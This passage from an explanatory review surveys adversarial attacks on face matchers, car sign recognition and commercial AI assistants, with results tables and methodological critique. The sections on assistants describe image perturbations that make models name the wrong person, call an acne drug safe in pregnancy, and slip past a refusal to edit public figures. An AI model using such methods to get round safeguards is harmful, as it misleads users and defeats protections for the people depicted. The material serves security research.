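The third column shows that DiPA left the face easier to detect than the earlier methods did, so it did not work by hiding the face from the detector. The comparison gives DiPA an advantage, however, because the earlier methods were designed for printing or for image files. The paper argues that the smoothness penalty is unnecessary on a screen, but the version with the penalty did better on the camera.

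Five volunteers each tried five patches per method, five times per patch, for a total of 125 trials per method. All five success rates are multiples of 4%, the share of one patch in 25, although 125 trials allow steps of 0.8%. Most likely the five tries with a patch nearly always gave the same result, so the study has about 25 data points per method. If so, the better version of DiPA worked with 14 of 25 patches and the best earlier method with 7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, even if patches made for the same person were independent.

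The study tested only dodging. In its scenario, a smart door fails to recognise an authorised user, who gains little because the door stays shut. The attack would be more useful against a camera that searches for banned people, but a guard could easily spot someone holding a glowing phone to their mouth. Leonenkova and colleagues report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not defeat the camera, which suggests that the computed pattern matters, but they give no rate for these controls. They did not test proprietary defences. They informed the camera's maker of the results but do not name it.

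### Small changes sent to three cloud services

Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, measured more directly how well attacks developed on open models work against commercial products. They sent impersonation images made with ten methods to the face comparison services of Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. Their own method trains a generator network to add a faint change to a photograph. They paired 10 source faces with 100 targets, and the whole test used digital files, without a camera.

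Each vendor recommends several thresholds, which correspond to one false match in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 comparisons between different people. The table shows three of the ten methods. The second column gives the success rate on ArcFace, whose weights the attacker could see, and the columns after it give the rates for two of the services.

| Method | ArcFace, full access | Aliyun, 1 in 1,000 | Aliyun, 1 in 10,000 | Face++, 1 in 1,000 | Face++, 1 in 10,000 |
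|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| Gradient-sign steps with momentum | 100% | 72.3% | 36.7% | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| AdvFaceGAN | 96.6% | 93.5% | 79.3% | 95.3% | 89.8% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which fits its change closely to one network, lost almost all its effect on the commercial systems. AdvFaceGAN, which trained against several open models at once, kept most of its effect. Success on an open model is therefore a poor guide to success on a commercial product. The effect of the match threshold also varies by vendor. The stricter setting halved the momentum attack's success rate on Aliyun but lowered it by only about ten percentage points on Face++. Huang et al. give no results for the strictest recommended setting, which still allows ten times as many false matches as NIST's default of one in a million.

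Face++ recommends three thresholds, about 62, 69 and 74 out of 100. If the figures in Leonenkova and colleagues' DiPA table are the service's own scores divided by 100, the average patched face scored 75.5 and would still have matched at all three.

Huang et al. imagine an employee who wants to let an outsider into a building. The employee submits a portrait that matches both of them, and the outsider then shows the camera an unaltered face, so a check for photographs and masks would not detect the attack. The portrait must resemble the employee's existing photographs closely enough for the system to accept it. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, between 58% and 68% of the AdvFaceGAN images matched both people, depending on the service. Huang et al. suggest taking enrolment photographs with a live camera instead of accepting uploads, which would prevent this attack without changing the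 matcher.

### Synthetic faces that match someone else

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated new faces instead of altering photographs. Each face looks to people like someone other than the target, often of another gender or ethnicity, but the matcher accepts it as the target.

The method depends on the geometry of embeddings. Many face models represent a face as a direction in a 512-dimensional space and score two faces by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Two random directions are almost at right angles, and their cosine typically differs from 0 by only about 0.04. One open matcher in the study accepts a match at 0.24, so strangers hardly ever match by accident. Kim and colleagues proved that if a random direction in d dimensions is replaced by the nearest one that uses only k of them, the squared cosine between the two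 is k/d on average. With 100 of 512 dimensions, the cosine is about √(100/512), or 0.44, which is well above the threshold, so an attacker needs to reproduce only about a fifth of the dimensions.

One attack on face recognition uses 100 directions in the embedding space that are typical of faces sharing one trait, such as being male. Given a woman's face, it finds the nearest embedding that can be built from those directions alone. This embedding still matches her, but it corresponds to a face that looks like a man's. A second network, trained to turn embeddings back into pictures, generates an image of that face.

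Commercial face matchers don't reveal their embeddings, but some return similarity scores. Kim and colleagues had one such service compare the target's photograph with 100 fixed reference faces, then used the 100 scores to build a synthetic face. They call the attack non-adaptive because no comparison depends on the result of an earlier one. Vendors can look for the long series of nearly identical images that an ordinary query attack sends, but this attack doesn't send one. It does require a one-time preparation, in which the service also compares the reference faces with one another, a further 4,950 distinct pairs.

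The table shows results for CompareFaces, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. The targets were women, and the synthetic faces looked male. The threshold of 0.8 is the service's default, and Amazon recommends 0.99 for law enforcement. An attempt counted as a success only if the service declared a match and a classifier judged the synthetic face male.

| Target photographs | Attacker's use of the service | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
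|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | None | 47.96% | 7.06% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 100 scores per target | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| FairFace | None | 0.01% | 0% |
| FairFace | 100 scores per target | 93.87% | 13.70% |

Without queries, the attack failed completely on FairFace, a collection in which most of the faces are not white. Kim and colleagues explain that public training sets contain mostly white faces, so two models agree less about other faces. With queries, the returned scores made up for this. On a third collection, of celebrity portraits, the attack with queries succeeded in 92.0% to 99.2% of attempts at the default threshold and 8.6% to 41.0% at the strict one, depending on the trait. The attack worked less well on Tencent's service, where it succeeded on Labeled Faces in the Wild in 56% to 82% of attempts at the looser of two thresholds and 4% to 25% at the stricter.

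These rates probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the success measure compares each synthetic face with the same photograph that the attacker had scored, whereas a real system usually holds a different photograph of the person. For the celebrity portraits, Kim and colleagues also report a test against a second photograph, but all 22 figures are identical to those of the first test, which is almost certainly a mistake.

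Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on complete products. Using their own selfies, they made synthetic profile pictures and registered them on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. Each app checked the researcher's live face against the false profile and awarded a verification badge. A spoof check would not have helped, because the live face was real. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Amazon's matcher, but nobody has confirmed which one Tinder uses. The researchers do not say how many attempts failed, except that the attack was only "partially effective" on Tinder. The test also shows that hiding an app's match scores is a limited defence, because an attacker can open an account with the company that supplies the matcher and collect scores there.

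A synthetic face has no original picture, so there is no perturbation budget ε. The error is of the same kind, since the matcher treats two faces as the same person when people see them as different, but defences built around small changes may not apply. Kim and colleagues' attack succeeded against a face matcher with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, but two adversarially trained matchers withstood it. The version of the attack that used no scores did better on those two than the version that used them, so part of their resistance may come from the unusual scores they give.

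Adding noise to the returned scores would weaken the attack but also somewhat reduce accuracy. A stricter threshold also helps, because the attacker needs at least dτ² directions to reach a cosine of τ, or about 30 for a threshold of 0.24 and 82 for 0.40. Raising the threshold of an existing model would reject too many genuine users, so Kim and colleagues trained a prototype that gives higher scores to pairs of photographs of the same person. Depending on the trait, between 2.5% and 15.5% of synthetic faces matched on the prototype, compared with 96.7% or more on two ordinary models.

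### Road signs: thirty attacks on four cars

Attacks on road-sign systems are better measured than attacks on face recognition, because researchers can drive a car past an altered sign and read the result on the dashboard. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Eykholt and colleagues were the first to investigate the robustness of traffic sign classifiers. They put printed black-and-white stickers on real signs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that their method, RP2, could make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. These early experiments attacked research models whose weights the researchers could see.

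In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such patterns work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from well-known brands and concentrated on hiding attacks, which keep the car from detecting a sign. They chose RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, because these had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt all three methods.

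Each method produced one pattern on each of two open models. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, giving five car-sign pairs and 30 combinations in all. The researchers drove past each pattern three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. Without an attack, the cars recognised every sign. The table counts the patterns that worked.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit sign |
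|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 patterns worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The methods also ranked differently than in those papers. FTE had the best record there, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but failed in every test here. RP2 had the worst record but completely hid a stop sign from one car.

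Three runs per combination is a small sample, as were the three wearers of the eyeglass frames. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang, Xie and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would take more than ten hours per car, during which the light would change. The overall result is much more certain than any single entry, because 84 runs with the unsuccessful patterns produced no successes.

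### How a car's memory changes the odds

How cars handle a sign after first detecting it may be part of the explanation. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the detection every time, while Car 1 never did. The cars that retain a detection clear it only after passing the sign's location, regardless of how much time has elapsed.

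If a car remembers a sign after one clear sighting, an attack that hides the sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to work only once. Suppose a pattern fails in every video frame from the first half of the approach and works in every frame from the second half. Its average success rate over all frames is 50%, but it would always fake a sign successfully and never hide one.

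To correct the usual average, the researchers divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works in each. The corrected rates are

hiding success = f₁^c × f₂^c × … × fₙ^c

fake-sign success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^c × (1 − f₂)^c × … × (1 − fₙ)^c,

with c = d / (n·v·t). Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is how long it must see a sign to remember it. The product v·t is the distance covered in that time, so d/(v·t) is the number of chances the car has to remember the sign. The exponent c spreads those chances over the n stretches.

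For RP2, with full access to the research model it attacked, Wang, Xie and colleagues measured these rates on a stop sign.

| Distance from the sign | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the sign was hidden | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The average is 56.8%, but a car that remembers signs would miss this one much less often. A car that travels at 10 metres per second, about 22 mph, and needs one second to remember a sign covers 10 metres in that time. It therefore has three chances over 30 metres, and c is 30 / (6 × 10 × 1), or 0.5. Multiplying the six rates gives 0.0065, and the square root of that is 0.081. The car misses the sign only about 8% of the time, mostly because the pattern is weak between 5 and 15 metres. The published figure, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to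 one second, is 6.6%. A fake sign with the same six rates would always appear, because it works in every frame of the farthest stretch.

On six research models that the attacker could not see, the SIB attack's corrected success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one. Face gates that keep taking pictures likewise favour impersonation over dodging, because an impersonator has to succeed only once, while someone dodging recognition has to succeed in every picture.

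The correction doesn't fully explain the car results. All six patterns failed on Car 1, which has no such memory, and the only successes were on Car 2, which has one. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the open models probably explain much of the failure. The formula also multiplies the rates as if success in one stretch were independent of success in the next. A pattern that reliably confuses a particular detector would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

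Fake signs have since done much better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters, 60 centimetres square, made with an image generator and meant to look like artwork to people and like a sign to a detector. On two commercial cars, a fake 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers drove each car away between runs to clear its memory. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

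A car can show a road sign on its dashboard without changing how it drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians walking together carried patterns that a detector identified as a stop sign. In several tests, the detector identified the sign in a large share of frames, but the car did not stop.

### What hidden products and settings leave open

These tests can show that a product is open to attack as configured on the day, but they are much worse at giving the odds that an attack will succeed. Each pattern tested on the cars either worked every time or failed every time, so the 6.67% success rate is not the chance that any given attempt will work. Someone who owns Car 2 could try six patterns in private and choose one of the two that work. The 4% steps in the DiPA results suggest that the camera behaved similarly. An attacker can therefore expect to do better than the average if the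 product is on sale or the cloud service accepts new customers, but cannot rehearse like this against a border agency's matcher that runs on the agency's own servers.

The threshold has a large effect wherever researchers have measured it. On Amazon's service, the same synthetic faces matched 93.87% of the time at the default setting and 13.70% of the time at the setting for police. Leonenkova and colleagues do not report their camera's threshold, so it is unclear whether the 56% figure came from a strict device, which is easier to dodge, or a loose one. Most dating apps, door camera makers and employers do not publish their settings either.

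Another difficulty is that some studies do not name the products they tested. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars and, by agreement with the manufacturers, disclose only that the cars are among five named models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts the sales of all five brands, although they tested only four, and assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%. Concealment protects drivers while a manufacturer repairs the fault, but it prevents other researchers from checking the repair. Audits that compared commercial face analysis across groups of people named the companies, so later researchers could test the same products again.

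A cloud vendor can also replace its model overnight, and a car or camera may receive an update, so a success rate from 2025 may no longer apply to the product sold under the same name. The tests also reveal little about why a product is vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues could only guess why Car 2 was easier to fool than the research models. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may be slow to adopt newer detectors. Only the manufacturer can tell which explanation is right, and the answer determines whether the next update will remove the weakness.

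## Tests on AI assistants that describe images and name people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions about photographs, and some will name famous people in them. Like the makers of face recognition cameras, their makers keep the weights private, but they did not build the assistants to match faces. Attacks therefore have to change how the assistant represents the whole picture.

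### How an assistant turns a picture into words

An assistant that describes images runs on a vision-language model, which first cuts the image into small squares. Claude's squares measure 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Vision*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36, or 1,296, squares. In most current systems, a network called a vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, and another component converts these into a form that the language model can use alongside words (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). The language model then writes its answer from the converted embeddings and the user's question. If an attacker alters a dog photograph so that its embeddings match those of a panda photograph, the language model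 will describe a panda.

An attacker cannot compute gradients through a closed encoder, but many open systems use CLIP, the public image-and-caption model. A closed model may contain a relative of CLIP. Even if it doesn't, encoders trained for similar purposes may arrange pictures in similar ways. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how far this is true. For each encoder, they took its representations of 1,000 photographs, subtracted the average, and calculated how alike every two photographs then were. If K and L are the resulting tables for two encoders, their agreement is

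Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² ),

which equals 1 when the tables are the same up to scale. The researchers compared CLIP encoders with those of two open assistants, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Agreement was not highest at the last layer, which earlier attacks had used, but somewhat before it. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for a closed model, so the evidence there is indirect: attacks computed on CLIP often work.

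### The identity experiment

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used a method that other researchers had proposed a decade earlier, to show how little skill an attacker needs. They start with a source photograph s and a target t, which can be another image or a short text, and look for the image x that maximises

cos( f₁(x), f₁(t) ) + … + cos( fₖ(x), fₖ(t) ), with no value of x more than 8/255 away from s.

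The functions f₁ to fₖ are public CLIP encoders. The researchers ran 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, randomly changing the image along the way, as in other transfer attacks. They then sent the finished images to six production models: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

For the identity experiment, the researchers chose ten public figures, among them Elon Musk, Beyoncé, Jackie Chan, Shah Rukh Khan and Taylor Swift. They altered a photograph of each person to make models name each of the other nine in turn, which gave 90 images, and asked the models to identify the person. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because these models decline to name people. The other four failed to name the true person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the chosen target in 22% to 54%. The remaining failures were other wrong answers or no answer.

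| Model | Named the chosen target | Another wrong answer, or no name | Named the true person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 41.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 38.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 62.2% | 15.6% |

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models named these people correctly in unaltered photographs, so the 84% to 96% cannot be attributed to the attack alone. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, recognised only two of the celebrities in a pilot test with ordinary pictures. A model like that would have had a high failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even without an attack. The four models they tested probably do much better on people this famous, but showing each model the ten original photographs would have provided the missing baseline.

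The rate for the chosen target is the better measure of what the attack achieved because it depends much less on the baseline. A model that fails to recognise Shakira is not especially likely to answer "Jackie Chan". Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, similarly criticise other attacks on vision-language models, whose reported success rates of 60% to 80% combine cases where the attack only disturbed the answer with cases where it produced the attacker's chosen content.

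The 90 images also come from only ten source photographs, so a photograph that is unusually easy to alter counts nine times. Success varied with the gender and ethnicity of the two people, though the groups were too small to support conclusions. At a perturbation budget of 4/255 the models almost never named the target, and at 16/255 they did so much more often than at 8/255.

### News articles and image searches

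Zhang and colleagues also altered a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest towards a picture of Musk, then asked whom the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered "Musk" five times out of five. Gemini and Llama did not name Musk, but they did not recognise the real subject either. When the researchers altered only the photograph, the attack failed on every model because the models could read the article's text. Even when the whole screenshot was altered, the model read the printed headline and gave the right name if asked what the article said about the person.

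Search engines made similar errors. Google's reverse image search identified Donald Trump in an ordinary photograph, but returned results about Musk for a version altered to be identified as Musk. For an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results. These are single demonstrations without a success rate, but they suggest that an assistant that checks a face by searching the web with the same picture may get the same error.

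### When the user sees a different picture

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on an assistant works only if the photograph still looks ordinary, because the user sees it before trusting the assistant's answer. An attack on an unstaffed gate can be conspicuous. They call the result "AI authority laundering", since the attacker's claim reaches the user as the assistant's own judgement. They add that training a model to be honest doesn't help, because the model honestly reports what it has misperceived.

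Their best example uses a medicine instead of a face. They altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement, and asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. Five of the six models answered that it was safe in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning. A wrong answer can do harm here because the user can see which medicine is in the picture but doesn't know whether it is safe. The attack had to change pixel values by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, to overcome the printing on the box.

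In another test, the researchers altered eight photographs of historical events, such as the Moon landing, towards the text "fake news" and asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. However, the pictures really had been altered, and in a separate test the models could pick out the altered image in a pair by its visible noise, so an answer such as "this image appears altered" is partly right. The experiment also had no control for noise that was not aimed at "fake news".

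The argument is weaker for famous faces. Someone who asks about a photograph of Beyoncé and gets the answer "Jackie Chan" will notice the mistake. To succeed, the attacker needs either a face the user does not know, like that of the man in the arrest article, or a later step in which no person checks the name. The 90 pairings measure how often the model errs, which is weak evidence of how often a user would believe it.

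Zhang and colleagues concede that the changes are not fully invisible, especially at high resolution, and they did not test how many people notice them. They argue that a false claim can spread even if it fools only some users. Long answers can also reveal the attack. Asked an open question about an altered picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, Grok 4.2 went on to mention Roaccutane, the target. An attacker can prevent this by asking for one sentence, but not if they only post the picture and other people write the questions. It is also unclear how often anyone would use this attack when a false caption is simpler.

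### Whether naming a celebrity is biometric identification

*Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) used two methods to look for candidates in politicians' pictures on Instagram, and the methods show how an assistant differs from a biometric system. One detected each face and compared its embedding with stored portraits of the candidates. The other sent the picture to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a written request to verify that a given politician was in it.

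An assistant used in the second way has no gallery and no match threshold that an operator could raise. It can name a person only if its training data or the picture links the name to the face, which excludes most private individuals. It may also rely on clothes, setting or printed text, as the news screenshots show. The attack also shifts a general-purpose image embedding, whereas a face matcher uses one trained to keep different people apart. The identity results are therefore not evidence that a passport gate would accept Beyoncé as Jackie Chan. The tests on commercial face comparison services are far more direct evidence on that question.

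A wrong name can damage someone's reputation whichever kind of system produced it. Reverse image search is closer to biometric identification because it compares a picture with a stored collection, though the collection contains web images rather than enrolled faces.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Some companies avoid the problem by having their assistants decline to name people. Anthropic states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so", on a page that covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it could steer its image-reading model, GPT-4V, to refuse more than 98% of such requests in tests that included celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees.

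A model that refuses to name anyone gives the attacker no name to change, so Zhang and colleagues had nothing to measure for two of the six models. But the refusals were not consistent. When they altered a *New York Times* article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki towards a picture of Musk, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named Musk in every attempt, although the article gave the actor's name. Both had declined with the drug arrest article. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the criminal subject triggered those refusals. The models may also be more willing to name someone when a news article seems to supply the name. Either way, whether they refused depended on the picture and its context, and an attacker controls the picture.

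Rules that protect only famous people are easier to get around, because the model must recognise the person before the rule applies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview declines to edit pictures of public figures. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures so that the model would match them to ten computer-generated faces, then asked it for a new image of each person smoking a cigar by a pool.

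| Picture submitted | Requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Computer-generated face | 100% |
| Public figure, unaltered | 0% |
| Public figure, altered towards a generated face | 86% |

In a sample of the results, most images showed the real public figure exactly, and the rest showed a lookalike. The researchers think that the safety check relies on the embedding, while the image generator reproduces what is visible. In face recognition this is called dodging, which was also easier than impersonation in the identity experiment and in most tests on face matchers. The unaltered photographs provide a baseline here, which the identity experiment lacks.

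Refusing to name people also does not stop an assistant from comparing faces. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a generated picture of a woman beside a copy altered towards a man, and asked it to confirm that both showed the same person. Claude declined to identify anyone but described two people of different genders.

### Newer models and the vendors' response

Later studies have attacked newer models with everyday scenes instead of faces. They count an attack as successful if a language model judges that the assistant's description of the altered picture matches its description of the target picture. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded on 52% of images with GPT 5.4, 40% with Claude 4.6 and 53% with Gemini 3.1. With a limit of 16/255, the rates were between 77% and 82%. So GPT and Claude models are about as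 easy as Gemini to mislead about a picture's contents, even though they usually decline to name the people in it.

Jia and colleagues tested older and newer models with one attack, using a budget of 16/255 and the same 1,000 pairs of images. They tested the newer models in August 2026.

| Older model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6, three versions | 55.7% to 61.4% |
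| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The GPT and Claude updates reduced the success rate somewhat, but the Gemini update did not. Simple filters helped only partly. On six of the older commercial models, compressing the images lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a network trained to clean images lowered it to 58.7%. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered at once and on 70% when it reasoned at length. The attacks also work outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, used through their ordinary web pages, describing an altered image of a panda as a dog.

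Neither Nie and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues repeated the identity experiment, so its figures apply only to the four models it tested, the newest of which dates from April 2026. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the maker of Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no reply.

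## Whether some groups of people are easier to attack

In the trial of printed glasses, one wearer passed as the chosen victim in every photograph, while another did so in only about one in six. If differences like this follow race, gender or age, attacks on face recognition also become a question of fairness. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether they do, because a system may be equally accurate for two groups on ordinary photographs even though a much smaller change is enough to make it misidentify people in one of them.

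### Distance from the boundary

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, named this difference robustness bias. Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. For a group P and a distance τ (tau), they compute

I_P(τ) = (images in P that the model gets right and that lie farther than τ from the boundary) / (all images in P).

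A group's robustness can be measured as the share of its images that an attacker cannot make the model misclassify by changing each image by at most τ. A model has no robustness bias if, among the images it classifies correctly, this share is about the same for every group at every τ.

"Fairness Through Robustness" gives a toy example with two kinds of points, round and cross, and a line that classifies all of them correctly. An attacker who can move each point by up to τ can push 70% of the round points across the line, but only 30% of the crosses. A different line also classifies every point correctly, but the same attacker can push 30% of each kind across it. Measuring accuracy on unaltered data would not reveal this difference between the two classifiers.

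Nanda and colleagues measure a group's robustness by the area under the curve I_P(τ), which they compare with the area for everyone else. This measure mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy, because the area equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified images from the decision boundary. Suppose the correctly classified images of two groups lie 0.5 from the boundary on average, but the model is right about 80% of one group and 60% of the other. The areas are 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group scores 25% worse, even though its correctly classified images are no easier to attack.

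Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a deep network, but any successful attack gives an upper bound. If an altered image at distance 0.4 gets a different answer, the boundary is at most 0.4 away. The researchers used Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the image to find the nearest boundary. They used the certified radius from randomised smoothing as a lower bound. But this lower bound applies to the smoothed classifier and the upper bounds apply to the original network, so they are not bounds on the same distance.

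The researchers checked these methods on a simple linear model, where they could compute the distances exactly. They asked whether each of 151 groups, defined by label, race or gender across five datasets, was more or less robust than the rest. Both attacks agreed with the exact answer in 125 cases (83%) and smoothing in 101 (67%), while guessing would be right about half the time.

### Results on age classifiers

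Nanda and colleagues then trained six networks on UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 face photographs, to sort people into five age groups. In all six, predictions were less robust for photographs labelled "Black" than for the rest, and more robust for those labelled "Asian". They were also less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and more robust for children under 15. For other groups, the direction of the difference varied between networks. On Adience, another face collection, the researchers found hardly any difference between men and women.

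Part of the racial gap may come from ordinary differences in accuracy, since the networks put only 66% to 71% of the UTKFace photographs in the right age group and the score counts each wrong answer as a distance of zero. The researchers reduced the bias by adding a penalty for unequal robustness during training. They call predicting age from a face a flawed task and used it only to show that the bias exists. A network that sorts faces by age has different decision boundaries from one that tells people apart, so the result does not carry over directly to a face matcher.

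### Stock filters on three commercial services

In *Two-Face* (2021), Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues audited the face analysis services of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. They call the audit adversarial, but instead of computing attacks they altered photographs with filters from GIMP, a free image editor. One filter adds coloured grain, another swaps neighbouring pixels, and a third imitates the dots of newspaper print. The services had to estimate gender, age to within four years and, for some pictures, whether the person was smiling.

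The photographs came from three main sources: 1,600 small pictures of 80 Black and white celebrities, 7,000 pictures from FairFace split equally among seven ethnic groups, and 597 studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The table shows the gap in gender accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Photographs and filter | Service | Gap, unaltered | Gap, filtered | Lowest accuracy after filtering |
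|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, grain | Microsoft | 1.0 | 36.3 | Black men and women |
| FairFace, grain | Amazon | 10.0 | 73.6 | East Asian men |
| FairFace, grain | Microsoft | 20.2 | 30.6 | Black men |
| Portraits, newsprint | Amazon | 7.7 | 71.8 | Black men |
| Portraits, newsprint | Face++ | 21.3 | 93.3 | Black women |
| Portraits, newsprint | Microsoft | 1.0 | 11.5 | Black women |

The largest gaps probably have more to do with gender than with race. The services label each face male or female, and one that defaults to a single label when a picture is noisy will be right about nearly everyone of that gender and wrong about nearly everyone else. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested portraits of Indians and of Americans of mixed ethnicity. With the newsprint filter, Amazon was 58 to 64 percentage points less accurate for men than for women, while Face++ was 63 to 69 points less accurate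 for women. In the detailed FairFace results, Amazon's 73.6-point gap is between East Asian women and East Asian men, who differ only in gender, although the researchers' summary names Latino women as the group with the higher accuracy.

Microsoft's result on the celebrity pictures is different because its service did equally badly on Black men and Black women. Missed faces appear to count as wrong answers, and Microsoft found a face in only 683 of the 1,600 grainy pictures, so it may have missed more Black faces. Amazon found a face in only 20 of them. Its gap between groups stayed below two points because it failed on nearly everyone, so a small gap does not always mean that a service works well.

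Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire its estimates of gender, age, smiling and emotion. These include all three audited tasks, so Microsoft's rows in the table are mainly of historical interest. Jaiswal and colleagues did not audit face matching.

### Five million corrupted photographs

Face recognition begins with face detection. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this step on a much larger scale in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They took 66,662 photographs from four collections and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five strengths each. They ran the resulting 5,066,312 images, including the originals, through the commercial detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three open ones, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

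Stability was measured by how closely the detector's box around the face in each corrupted picture matched its box in the clean version. The detectors were always least stable for the oldest people. In the one dataset with ratings of skin type, all six detectors were less stable for people with darker skin, and five of the six were less stable in dim light. Across the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, stability was lower for people who looked masculine to the annotators in 19 and for people who looked feminine in four. Overall, the disparities were no smaller in the commercial detectors than in the open ones.

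Dooley and colleagues were surprised by the result for gender, because earlier audits of face analysis had mostly found more errors for women. They suggest that longer hair may make a woman's head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this. Their measure may understate some gaps because it treats the detector's output on the clean picture as correct, so a face missed both before and after corruption doesn't lower the score.

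The benchmark explicitly excludes adversarial changes. It is more relevant to reliability than to evasion, because a gate that fails to detect a traveller's face may turn that person away even when nobody is attacking the system, and an attacker cannot open a turnstile by going undetected.

### Drawn beards and lipstick

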